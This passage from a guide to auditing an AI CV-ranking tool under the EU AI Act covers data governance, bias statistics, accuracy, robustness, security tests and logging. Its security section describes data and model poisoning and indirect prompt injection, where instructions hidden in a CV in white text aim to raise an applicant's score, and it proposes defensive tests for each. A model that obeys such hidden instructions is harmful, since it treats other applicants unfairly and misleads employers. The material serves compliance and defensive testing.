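| (2)(e) Availability, quantity and suitability | The number of CVs per country, occupation and group, beside the number needed | Recount them |
| (2)(f) Examination for bias | A plan that names the groups and pass marks in advance | Repeat the bias test, and add a group the company left out |
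| (2)(g) Measures against bias | A log that links each bias to a measure | Compare results before and after on new CVs |
| (2)(h) Gaps, and how to address them | A list of gaps, each with an owner and a date | Look for thinly covered groups that the list omits |
| (3) Relevant and sufficiently representative | A comparison of the data with the expected applicants | Repeat it with applicants from a pilot customer |
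| (3) Free of errors and complete, to the best extent possible | Error rates, with reasons for the errors that remain | Check 200 entries against the original CVs |
| (4) Fit with the setting of use | A list of countries, sectors and types of job | Compare the list with the sales plan |

A CV is personal data, so point (b) requires the company to know why it was originally collected. If someone sent a CV to a logistics firm in 2021, the purpose was to apply for a job there. The GDPR separately determines whether reusing the CV is lawful. If two of the 20 CVs can be traced only to a folder called "import_old", the auditor records a finding, even if the CVs themselves are good.

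### Labels and the assumptions behind them

A label is the answer the model learns from, so labels based on past invitations can pass on recruiters' prejudices. datenschutz notizen's *BSI white paper on bias in artificial intelligence* summarises an example from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in which a selection system learns from data from a time when employers hired far more men than women. Even if such data represent past hiring perfectly, they can lead the system to favour men.

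The company could instead pay labellers to judge each CV. High agreement between labellers can be misleading when they reject most CVs. Suppose two labellers agree on 47 of 50 CVs, with one marking five as suitable and the other six. They would agree on about 40 by chance alone. They also agree on only four of the seven CVs that either of them thought suitable, which are the ones that matter for a shortlist.

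To find out which assumptions the tool has learned, the company can remove one item from each CV, such as the graduation year, and measure how much the score changes. If removing the graduation year changes many scores, the tool may be using it to estimate age. Punzi and colleagues list reports of these "ablation tests" as evidence for point (d), together with the opinions of experts in the field.

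Point (f) applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. If employers invite the applicants the tool ranks highest and the company retrains on those invitations, the tool learns from its own earlier rankings. An auditor should ask which training labels were created after an employer started using the tool, and whether the company has results from a version trained without them.

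### What "to the best extent possible" covers

Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ...". The qualification comes after the first two requirements, so it applies only to errors and completeness. Summaries can obscure this. Buscemi and colleagues, for example, put "to the extent possible" at the end of the whole list and leave out "sufficiently".

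A company therefore can't excuse unrepresentative data by saying that better data were hard to find. Suppose 4% of its CVs come from Poland, but it expects a quarter of its applicants to come from there. It can add a separate set of Polish CVs, because Article 10(3) allows several data sets to meet the requirement in combination, or it can postpone selling in Poland. The Act requires the data to be "sufficiently" representative, so how close the match must be is a matter of judgement. A reasonable minimum is enough CVs from each important group to measure how the tool treats that group.

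The Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", since nobody can remove every mistake from 40,000 CVs. If an auditor checks 200 entries and finds six wrong dates, the sample error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 6%. The company then has to show what it did to find errors and why it left the rest. "To the best extent possible" is a poor defence if a short script could have corrected them. The auditor should also check whose entries are wrong, because if all six errors concern foreign diplomas, that is a sign of bias.

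### A bias test with invented figures

The company runs version 2.3 on 4,000 past applications that it did not use for training. The tool shortlists 500 of the 2,500 applicants in group A (20%) and 240 of the 1,500 in group B (16%).

Testers can express the difference as a ratio or as a gap. The ratio is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80, so applicants in group B reach the shortlist at four-fifths the rate of group A. The gap is 20 − 16 = 4 percentage points.

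Another 4,000 applications would give a slightly different gap, so the company also needs a margin of error. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2,500 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 1,500) = 0.0124, or 1.24 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points, on either side of the measured gap, from about 1.6 to 6.4 points. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The formula treats applicants as independent, but those who apply for the same vacancy compete for places, so a careful tester would also recalculate the interval by resampling whole vacancies.

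The interval does not reveal the cause of the gap. An auditor should next ask for the results by type of job, which might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with many applicants | 125 of 1,250 (10%) | 105 of 1,050 (10%) |
| Other jobs | 375 of 1,250 (30%) | 135 of 450 (30%) |
| All jobs | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 240 of 1,500 (16%) |

Here the tool shortlists both groups at the same rate within each type of job. The overall gap arises because group B applied more often for jobs with a lot of competition. If the gap had remained within each type, the auditor would look for its cause in the labels and the CV features that affect the score.

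Small groups are harder to judge. Suppose the 4,000 applications include 60 from people with a particular disability, and the tool shortlists seven of them, or 11.7%, compared with 20% of group A. The 95% interval for the 11.7% rate, calculated with Wilson's method because the group is small, runs from about 6% to 22%. The true rate could be less than a third of group A's, or slightly higher than group A's. The result doesn't prove discrimination, but it isn't evidence of fair treatment either.

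The company would need about 450 such applicants to measure a rate near 12% to within three points. Until it has them, it should list the group as a data gap under point (h). It can also test pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention the disability, as it did for parental leave. This test doesn't need real applicants, but it can miss disadvantages that arise from other parts of a CV, such as an unusual school or several short jobs.

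Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, because a fair tool can look biased by chance. If the company compares 20 groups at the 95% level and the tool treats them all equally, about one comparison will still suggest bias. The company should therefore name its main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new data. Naming the comparisons in advance also keeps the company from running 20 tests and reporting only the ones that look good.

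### Is a ratio of 0.80 good enough?

The AI Act sets no numerical limit for bias. The figure of 0.80 comes from the "four-fifths rule", under which US agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule has no legal force in the EU. Under EU anti-discrimination law, the test is whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it is objectively justified.

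A single person can also change the result under this rule, since the tool just meets it with 240 people from group B on the shortlist and fails with 239. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.92, so the true ratio could easily be on either side of 0.80. The company can still choose 0.80, but it has to explain why that threshold is acceptable for job applicants.

Equality bodies can find discrimination without relying on a limit set in the AI Act. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both ruled in 2025 that Facebook's system for delivering job ads discriminated. Both rulings followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a wide gender gap in who saw the ads.

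### Why equal selection rates and equal error rates can conflict

Equal selection rates mean that the tool shortlists the same share of each group. Equal error rates mean that it rejects the same share of qualified applicants in each group and shortlists the same share of unqualified ones. A tool usually can't achieve both if the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others:

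- Group A: 240 qualified + 70 unqualified = 310 on the shortlist, or 31%.
- Group B: 160 qualified + 80 unqualified = 240 on the shortlist, or 24%.

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates differ by seven percentage points. To close the gap, the company could lower group B's cut-off score until 310 of its members are shortlisted, perhaps 180 qualified and 130 unqualified. A qualified applicant would then have a 90% chance of being shortlisted in group B and an 80% chance in group A. Setting a different cut-off for each group may itself be unlawful discrimination.

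The conflict follows from arithmetic. A group's selection rate is *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*, where *q* is the share of its applicants who are qualified, *t* is the share of those qualified applicants that the tool shortlists, and *f* is the share of unqualified applicants that it shortlists. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by (*q* of group A − *q* of group B) × (*t* − *f*), which is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 here. The difference disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

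The choice of measure depends partly on how far the company trusts its labels. Equal error rates are weak evidence of fairness if "qualified" only records whom past recruiters liked, because a tool that reproduced their prejudice could still score perfectly. Equal selection rates don't depend on that label, but they don't account for real differences between groups, such as the share of applicants who hold a required nursing licence. The company should report both measures, state which one it used for its pass mark, and explain why.

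### When the company may use sensitive data

The company can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The ordinary GDPR rules apply to data on sex and age. Ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership are among the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026, exceptionally allows a provider to process data in these categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that all six of the article's conditions are met.

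| Condition in Article 4a(1) | Document | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do | A report on tests with such data and what they missed | Whether the report is older than the sensitive data |
| (b) Limits on reuse, state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | A description of the separate database and of who holds the key to the names | Whether an ordinary engineer's account can match labels to names |
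| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people only | An access list, confidentiality agreements and an access log | Whether the log contains anyone who is not on the list |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | A data flow diagram and the supplier contracts | Whether the test sends group labels to the model's supplier |
| (e) Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | A deletion schedule and log | Whether copies remain in backups or on laptops |
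| (f) Reasons in the GDPR processing records | The entry explaining why sensitive data were necessary and other data were not enough | Whether the reasons match the report under (a) |

Because of condition (a), the company should try paired CVs and synthetic applicants first, and collect ethnic data only if it can show what those tests would miss. Guessing ethnic origin from names does not avoid the conditions, because the guesses probably count as sensitive data too. Some of the guesses will also be wrong.

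Condition (d) makes no exception for an outside auditor, but the auditor can avoid the problem by watching the company's staff run the test and taking away only the totals. Article 4a(2) lets employers use sensitive data to look for bias under the same conditions, so an employer that did this could not simply pass the data on to the company. The company would probably have to ask applicants for it directly.

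Condition (e) makes old results hard to repeat, so the auditor should repeat the bias test before the company deletes the data. Afterwards, the company can keep the totals, the test script and the digital fingerprint of the version so that a later reader can at least check the arithmetic.

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to member states on the proposed text, confirms that the safeguards in data protection law continue to apply under Article 4a. It also distinguishes Article 4a from a proposed GDPR exemption for unneeded sensitive data left in a data set. CVs often contain such data, for example membership of a church choir. Article 4a's permission to test for bias does not cover training the scoring component on these data.

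The company can use Article 4a before December 2027. According to Recital 9 of the European Union's amending regulation, the permission should already be available to providers preparing for the high-risk rules.

### What the draft standards propose

The draft standard on data, prEN 18284, covers design choices, collection and preparation. DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* adds that the standard defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. According to Davenport's outline, the June 2025 version has separate clauses on raw data and labels, and covers a data set from planning to retirement.

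That version also has a clause on the use of data sets, which emphasises the "semantic independence" of test data. The term suggests that test cases should differ from the training data in substance as well as in wording. Suppose an applicant sends slightly different CVs to three employers. If one is in the training data and the other two are in the test data, the tool is partly tested on a person whose CV it was trained on. An auditor can search for near-duplicates and ask the company to keep each person's CVs together, either in the training data or in the test data.

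The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from design choices. According to Davenport's June 2025 outline, it sets requirements for managing bias and a process for assessing it, and describes methods for reducing bias or its impact. Davenport marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed". Neither his outline nor DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) mentions a numerical limit on bias.

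The draft standard covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification. If the ranking tool's specification favours uninterrupted careers, the company might argue that the resulting disadvantage for parents is intended and so outside the standard. But Article 10(2)(f) covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination whether or not anyone wanted them, so an auditor should check the specification for bias as well as the results.

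The working group had planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, ETUC reported in February. The bias draft opened for public comment in October, according to Napolitano. Davenport's group was not standardising the rules on using sensitive data. He explained that the rules permit this use but don't require it, and that the group lacked the expertise to define terms such as "strictly necessary".

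Meanwhile, companies can use methods from documents that give no presumption of conformity. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2021) lists sources of bias, from labellers' prejudices to statistical errors, and ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to reduce it. A smaller company may find it easier to start with the *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025), on the website of Estonia's equality commissioner, because it sets out the steps and includes a spreadsheet to fill in.

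### Models trained on data the company has never seen

The example company trains its own scoring component, so Article 10 clearly covers the CVs it uses for training, validation and testing. It is less clear whether the article also covers the data the supplier used to build the licensed general-purpose model. The company has never seen those data and can't say whether they are representative of job applicants.

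The narrow reading relies on Article 10(6), which applies the data requirements only to test data if a provider develops a system without techniques that involve training AI models. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues follows this reading, so its data questions cover only test data. One argument for this reading is that a provider can choose and inspect only its own data. Another is that the Act regulates model suppliers separately. It is also hard to say what "representative" would mean for text that the supplier collected before anyone thought of using the model for recruitment.

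Article 10(1) can also be read more widely, because it covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", and every language model is a product of such training. Under the narrow reading, a company could avoid the rules on training data by buying a model instead of building one, and nobody would have to show that the data suited the use. The wider reading would prevent this but could require proof that no customer can obtain. The July 2026 amendment kept the disputed phrases, so it did not settle the question.

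The example company has a weaker case for the narrow reading than a company that trains nothing. Article 10(6) refers to the development of the whole system, and the ranking tool includes a component that the company trained. The company would have to argue that its system was not "developed on the basis of" the supplier's data, even though the tool depends on the supplier's model. If the company fine-tuned the licensed model by training it further on CVs, Article 10 would clearly cover those CVs, but the dispute would remain.

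The company should record which interpretation it follows and why, and ask the supplier for what the contract allows. It can list the unseen data as a gap under Article 10(2)(h) and address it with tests. In a hypothetical example, the licensed model extracts the text from each CV before the company's own component scores it. The auditor asks staff to extract the text of 1,000 CVs by hand, then compares the rankings based on these extracts with those based on the model's. If the difference between groups A and B is one point with the staff's extracts and four points with the model's, most of the four-point difference comes from the model. The company can then look for what the model omits from group B's CVs without seeing the training data.

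## How are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity tested?

An auditor also has to test the finished system, because good data do not guarantee that it works well. Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life.

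In its request for standards, the Commission describes accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than a percentage of correct answers. Robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity is resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds that the robustness and cybersecurity duties both require resilience against disruptions to performance. They differ mainly in whether someone causes the disruption deliberately. For example, a CV might move an applicant up the ranking by accident because of its unusual layout, or by design because the applicant hid an instruction in it. Attackers look for weaknesses that random errors rarely expose, so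 a good robustness report isn't evidence of security.

As with the other requirements, the Act sets no pass mark, so the provider chooses its accuracy metrics, justifies them in the technical file and declares the results in the instructions for use. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but in April 2026 it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing them, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

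### Choosing a metric and a pass mark

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never detected it could be about as accurate. Similarly, if 3,000 people apply for a job and 20 deserve an interview, a tool that rejects everyone decides correctly on 2,980 of them, or 99.3%.

An auditor can detect such a tool with two other measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the tool shortlists, and precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable. When recall is low, suitable applicants miss the chance of a job, and when precision is low, recruiters spend time on unsuitable applicants. Some metrics, such as the F1 score, combine the two into one number. A company can raise its F1 score while recall falls, so an auditor should ask for recall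 and precision separately.

The pass mark depends on how employers will use the tool. If the tool only sets the order in which a recruiter reads CVs, the company can defend a lower mark than if nobody opens a CV outside the top 20. Comparing the tool with human recruiters helps, but the company still has to choose whether the benchmark is the average recruiter or the best one, and explain its choice.

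### What a credible test plan contains

| Part of the plan | What the company settles before testing | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and limits | The measures, the pass marks, and how to treat the margin of error | Whether the plan is older than the first test result |
| Test data | Applications from people who do not appear in the training data | How often engineers have already used the same test set |
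| Conditions | The whole tool, with the files employers receive, including scans and phone photographs | Whether anyone tidied the files first |
| Groups | The groups and combinations of groups to report, and the number of applications needed for each | Whether the report covers every group in the plan |
| Version | The company's own components, the licensed model, its instructions and its settings | Whether all of them match the product intended for sale |

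A test set becomes less useful each time engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 1,000 applications and keep the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 88% and make unrelated errors, that version will typically score nearly 90% by luck. The company should therefore hold back a second set for the final test.

The exact version tested is also hard to identify. The company can take a digital fingerprint of its own files, but not of a licensed model that runs on the supplier's servers. For the licensed model, it can record the supplier's version number and score the same 50 reference CVs before and after the test. A larger shift in scores than usual suggests that the model changed in between.

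Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist of evidence, includes yes-or-no questions about whether a company has documented its error rates and completed robustness reports. A "yes" shows only that a report exists, so the auditor still has to read the test plan to find out whether a bad tool would have failed the tests.

### Why a result of 88% does not support "at least 88%"

In this invented test, a panel of three recruiters decides which of 1,000 applicants it would invite, without seeing the tool's ranking. The tool's shortlist agrees with the panel on 880 applications, or 88%. The standard error is:

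√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0103, or about 1.0 point

The 95% interval therefore extends 2.0 points on either side, from about 86% to 90%.

The sales team wants to advertise the tool as "at least 88% accurate". The test doesn't support that claim, because 88% is the middle of the range and the true rate could be lower. A tool with a true rate of 87% would agree with the panel on 880 or more of the 1,000 applications in nearly one test out of five. A larger test wouldn't help if the result stayed at 88%, because even with 4,000 applications the interval would start at about 87%. To support "at least 88%" with 1,000 applications, the tool would have to agree with the panel on about 900 of them.

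The company could declare "at least 86% agreement with a panel of recruiters", but that would still hide how the tool treats the applicants the panel liked:

| | Panel would invite | Panel would not invite |
|---|---|---|
| Tool shortlists | 140 | 60 |
| Tool does not shortlist | 60 | 740 |

A tool that shortlisted nobody would have agreed with the panel on 800 of the 1,000 applications, or 80%, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. The tool shortlisted 140 of the 200 applicants the panel chose, which gives a recall of 70%, with an interval of about 64% to 76%. If the pass mark for recall is 65%, the tool passes on the measured rate but fails on the lower end of the interval. The plan has to specify which figure counts, because otherwise the company can choose after seeing the result.

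The overall figure can also hide weak results for particular groups, and Annex IV requires the technical file to give the accuracy for specific groups of people. Suppose 120 of the CVs are translations. The tool agrees with the panel on 92 of these (77%) and on 788 of the other 880 (90%). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of older applicants but hardly any older women.

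A fair declaration for the instructions might read:

> We tested version 2.3 on 1,000 applications for office and care jobs in Germany and Poland. It agreed with a panel of three recruiters on 88% of applications (95% interval: 86% to 90%). It shortlisted 70% of the applicants whom the panel would have invited (64% to 76%). Agreement was lower for translated CVs, at 77% (69% to 84%).

Recital 74, which the Spanish agency AESIA (2025) quotes in its guide to accuracy, urges providers to communicate performance without "misleading statements". That is a reason to include the second figure, even though the sales team may dislike it. In the declaration, the company also makes clear that it measured agreement with recruiters, who can be wrong. Asking a fourth recruiter to judge the same applications would show how much recruiters disagree with each other. If she agrees with the panel on 850 applications,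 the tool's 880 looks better, although the tool may have learned prejudices that the panel shares.

### Repeated runs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same CV can get a different score on a second run. Settings that reduce the randomness do not always remove it. Testers therefore run the whole test several times.

Suppose the tool is run ten times and agrees with the panel on 874 to 886 applications each time, with an average of 880. The totals look stable, but 90 applicants moved on or off the shortlist at least once, so their results depended partly on luck. The company needs a separate limit for such changes, because the average doesn't reveal them. To reduce them, it could score each CV several times and use the average score, then repeat the test.

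Running the tool ten times on the same 1,000 applications shows how much its results vary between runs, but testing how well it handles different people requires more applications. If the company treated the 10,000 results as independent when calculating its interval, the margin would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.6, making the result look far more certain than it is.

Retraining can also change individual results without changing the average. Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar overall accuracy give different answers about the same person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) applies this concept to Article 15. To measure it, the company could train its scoring component ten times from different random starting points and count the applicants whose results differ between copies.

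### Robustness tests

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness requirement, separates the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". A report that only calls a tool "robust" specifies neither. For the ranking tool, the company might want an applicant's place on the shortlist to be robust to changes in wording.

AESIA's robustness guide (2025) describes a test of how changed wording affects a system that detects false police reports. The testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly change 5% of the words in each, and check whether the classification stays the same. This method needs care with CVs, because a random change can alter the meaning, for example by replacing "nurse" with "baker". A better test for CVs is to reword sentences without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "managed a team of five" with "led five people". The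 tester should also make some changes that ought to affect the result, such as removing a required licence, because a tool that ignored every change would pass the rewording test.

If 45 of 500 reworded CVs move on or off the shortlist, the engineers need to find out where the change began. Punzi and colleagues divide CV screening into stages that include extracting information, turning it into numbers, scoring and shortlisting. The engineers can compare the original and reworded CVs after each stage. AESIA notes that such tests cover only the samples tested, so passing with 500 office workers' CVs is weak evidence that the system would pass with builders' CVs.

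Removing a phone number from a CV should not affect the applicant's ranking. Removing the dates of a job may reasonably affect it, but the tool should flag the gap instead of estimating the dates. The auditor can also upload a scan that the tool cannot read. If the tool ranks that applicant last, a recruiter may never notice the failure. Recital 75 suggests designing systems to stop safely in such cases. Here, the tool could mark the CV "not scored" and send it to a recruiter.

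Article 15(4) also mentions backups as a way to achieve robustness. An auditor can test a backup by disconnecting the licensed model halfway through processing 3,000 applications. The worst result would be a normal-looking ranking of only the 1,500 applicants already processed, with no sign that the rest were missing. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues also includes deliberate faults of this kind.

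The people who apply next year may differ from those in the test set. Testers can simulate this by leaving one country, occupation or period out of the training data and then testing the tool on it. If agreement with the panel falls from 88% to 79% for applications from a sector left out of training, the company could collect more data, exclude that sector from the intended purpose or warn employers about the lower figure.

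Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. AESIA includes systems that learn through planned updates from collected data, as well as those that learn automatically. On that reading, the requirement covers the ranking tool if the company regularly retrains it on employers' invitations.

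The company can simulate the feedback loop before release. It trains a copy of the tool on the tool's own shortlists, uses that copy to produce the next shortlists, and repeats this five times. If the gap between two groups grows from one point to six, the loop is making a small bias worse. One remedy is to retrain the tool on recruiters' judgements of a random sample of applications, made without seeing the ranking.

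### Security tests

Article 15(5) lists five kinds of attack or weakness specific to AI. The tests below are suggestions for the ranking tool, and the testers should run them on a separate copy of it with invented applicants.

| Attack or weakness | How it might affect the tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone submits fake applications that later enter the training data | Add marked fake records, and see whether the checks catch them and whether the ranking changes |
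| Model poisoning | A component from outside contains behaviour that someone planted | Verify the component's source, and compare its results with those of a trusted version |
| Manipulated inputs | An applicant changes a CV slightly to gain a much higher score | Compare original and altered CVs that describe the same qualifications |
| Confidentiality attacks | A user extracts other applicants' data from the tool | Place invented personal details in the data and try to retrieve them |
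| Model flaws | A weakness in the model's design lets a user bypass a restriction | Look for unintended ways to change the score |

A CV can also contain instructions for the language model, perhaps in white text that a recruiter cannot see. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on cybersecurity, calls this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in a document rather than directly from the user. Applicants are allowed to send CVs but not to control the ranking, so they probably count as the "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5).

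The auditor tests for this by preparing pairs of CVs that differ only in a hidden instruction and comparing their scores over repeated runs. The test should cover several languages, file types and positions on the page. The company can check its defences separately, for example whether the tool removes invisible text before the model reads it or warns the recruiter about it. Warnings need their own test for false alarms, because some innocent CV templates contain hidden text.

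If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 30 successes if 3,000 applicants all tried. This figure applies only to the techniques the auditor used, and an applicant may find a new one. The company should therefore repeat the test after it changes the model, and add new techniques as they become known.

### What recent research and the draft standards offer

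Recent research has done more to interpret Article 15 than to test products against it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used published work on melanoma detection to explain the choices a provider faces, but did not test a system. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) splits the article into eight requirements, six on risks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and feedback loops, and two on processes and documentation. This breakdown can help an auditor check the coverage of a test plan, but it doesn't include results from similar tools that the example company could compare with its 88%.

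The standards on accuracy and robustness are at an early stage. The original plan was to cover both in prEN 18229-2, and guides from before mid-2026, including AESIA's, still refer readers to it. On 4 August 2026, CEN started separate projects on accuracy (Part 4 of the same series) and robustness (Part 5). The catalogue entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although CEN now describes the subject of Part 2 as transparency. A company that orders by title may get the wrong draft.

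Even a finished standard is unlikely to set a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to set out a procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. More specific documents are further along but only partly relevant. A draft on computer vision, which CEN plans to publish in March 2027, would matter for a tool that analyses images. ISO/IEC is also drafting a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which could help if the scoring component is a neural network.

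The cybersecurity draft is more advanced, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. It covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five threats in Article 15(5). It has separate clauses on when to test, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, and how to set acceptance criteria. The assumptions about knowledge matter because a former employee who knows how the scoring works can do more damage than an applicant who has seen only the job advertisement.

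CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in the draft that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical file. The draft does not cover conventional security, such as password protection and network security, so the company needs evidence on that too. But a conventional penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, may not check how the system handles a manipulated CV.

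The first edition of the standard may also contain known weaknesses. If the draft passes consultation and skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will defer the comments it received to the next version. An auditor who finds a gap in the standard should therefore still test for the problem.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity duty

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) offers another way to meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, but not the duties on accuracy and robustness. Under Article 12 of the CRA, published by the European Union, a high-risk AI system counts as compliant if it meets three conditions:

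1. The product meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

Under the third condition, the company cannot rely on a CRA declaration that covers only ordinary software security, because Article 15 also concerns poisoned data and manipulated inputs. An auditor should ask for the tests behind the declaration, including any that cover hidden instructions.

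The company must also check whether the CRA covers its tool. It probably does if employers install the software, but it may not if they use the tool only through a website. In that case, the company has to prove cybersecurity directly under Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, so this route will be available when the company launches in early 2028.

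This route does not normally change the conformity assessment, so the ranking tool would stay under internal control. Certain "important" and "critical" products are an exception, including some that control access to other systems. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system under internal control, its provider must follow the CRA's own assessment procedures for the cybersecurity requirements, which can involve an outside body.

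## What must the system log, and how is logging tested?

Accuracy and security tests show how a version behaves under test conditions. If a rejected applicant later asks why the tool ranked her 140th, the company needs a record of what the tool did when it ranked her. Article 12 of the AI Act therefore requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, so logs kept by hand do not meet the requirement.

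For most systems, the Act names the purposes of the logs and leaves the contents to the provider. The logs must help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitor the system after release;
- monitor its operation at the deployer.

The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. prEN 18229-1, CEN's draft European standard on logging, explains traceability under Article 12 to mean that the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose an employer starts using the ranking tool to decide which current employees to dismiss. The company can't see this change if the log records only scores, but it can if the log also records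 the type of task.

### Remote biometric identification

Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces with a database. The log must contain:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

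When police compare an image from a burglary with a database of photographs, Article 14(5) normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, so the log should identify them. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from this requirement.

The list omits the system version and the strength of the match, both of which an investigator would need to explain a false match. It also omits the input data from searches without a match, which protects people the system did not recognise but makes missed matches hard to investigate. Because the list is only a minimum, the provider must still decide what else to log for traceability.

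### How long to keep logs, and which records are not logs

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The company probably controls most of the logs if employers use the ranking tool through a website. If employers install the software, they probably control most of the logs, and the company needs a contractual right to see them. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An auditor can test the instructions by giving them to a recruiter and asking her to find last Tuesday's ranking.

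Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. CEN's draft requires a provider to consider whether a possible harm is irreversible and, if it is, to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job may be irreversible, and applicants might notice a pattern of discrimination only after a year. The company should record how it decided how long to keep the logs.

Before release, no log is old enough to show that the company keeps logs for the required six months, so the auditor checks the storage settings. If the hosting service deletes logs after 30 days by default, the company would be in breach a month after launch.

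Auditors also want development records, such as test reports, code changes and release approvals, but these are covered by Articles 11, 17(1)(k) and 18 rather than Article 12. Article 18 requires the company to keep both the technical file and the quality management documents for ten years. So in 2034 it must still have the test report for version 2.3, although it may have deleted every log of what that version did in 2028.

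Logs and development records depend on each other. A log entry can show that version 2.3 produced a ranking, but only the development records show what version 2.3 contained. CEN's draft standard for logging covers events during development and field tests as well as those in use, so a company that plans to follow it should switch on automatic logging before the final tests.

### The fields the ranking tool needs

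The entries below are invented. They describe one ranking of 212 applicants.

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 January 2028, 09:31:07, Central European Time | Put events in order |
| Event and ranking number | "Ranking finished", ranking 8841 | Find all entries for the same ranking |
| System version | 2.3, with its digital fingerprint | Confirm that the tested version was in use |
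| Model version | The supplier's version number, and the version of the instructions that the tool gives the model | Detect a change by the supplier or the company |
| Input reference | Vacancy 512, applicants 1 to 212, and a fingerprint of each CV | Find the files and confirm that nobody altered them |
| Settings | Nursing licence required, CVs in Polish | Separate the employer's choices from the tool's behaviour |
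| Output | Each applicant's score and position, with two scans marked "not scored" | See what the recruiter saw |
| Recruiter's action | User 17 opened 31 CVs, moved applicant 88 from 24th to 6th place and rejected 181 applicants without opening their CVs | See how far the recruiter relied on the ranking |

The last field matters because one risk in the risk file is that recruiters reject applicants without reading their CVs. If the log recorded only the rejections, the company could not tell whether this was happening. An auditor can check, for each row of the risk file, which log entry would reveal the problem. If none would, the log has a gap, or the risk at least needs another form of monitoring.

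### A reconstruction test

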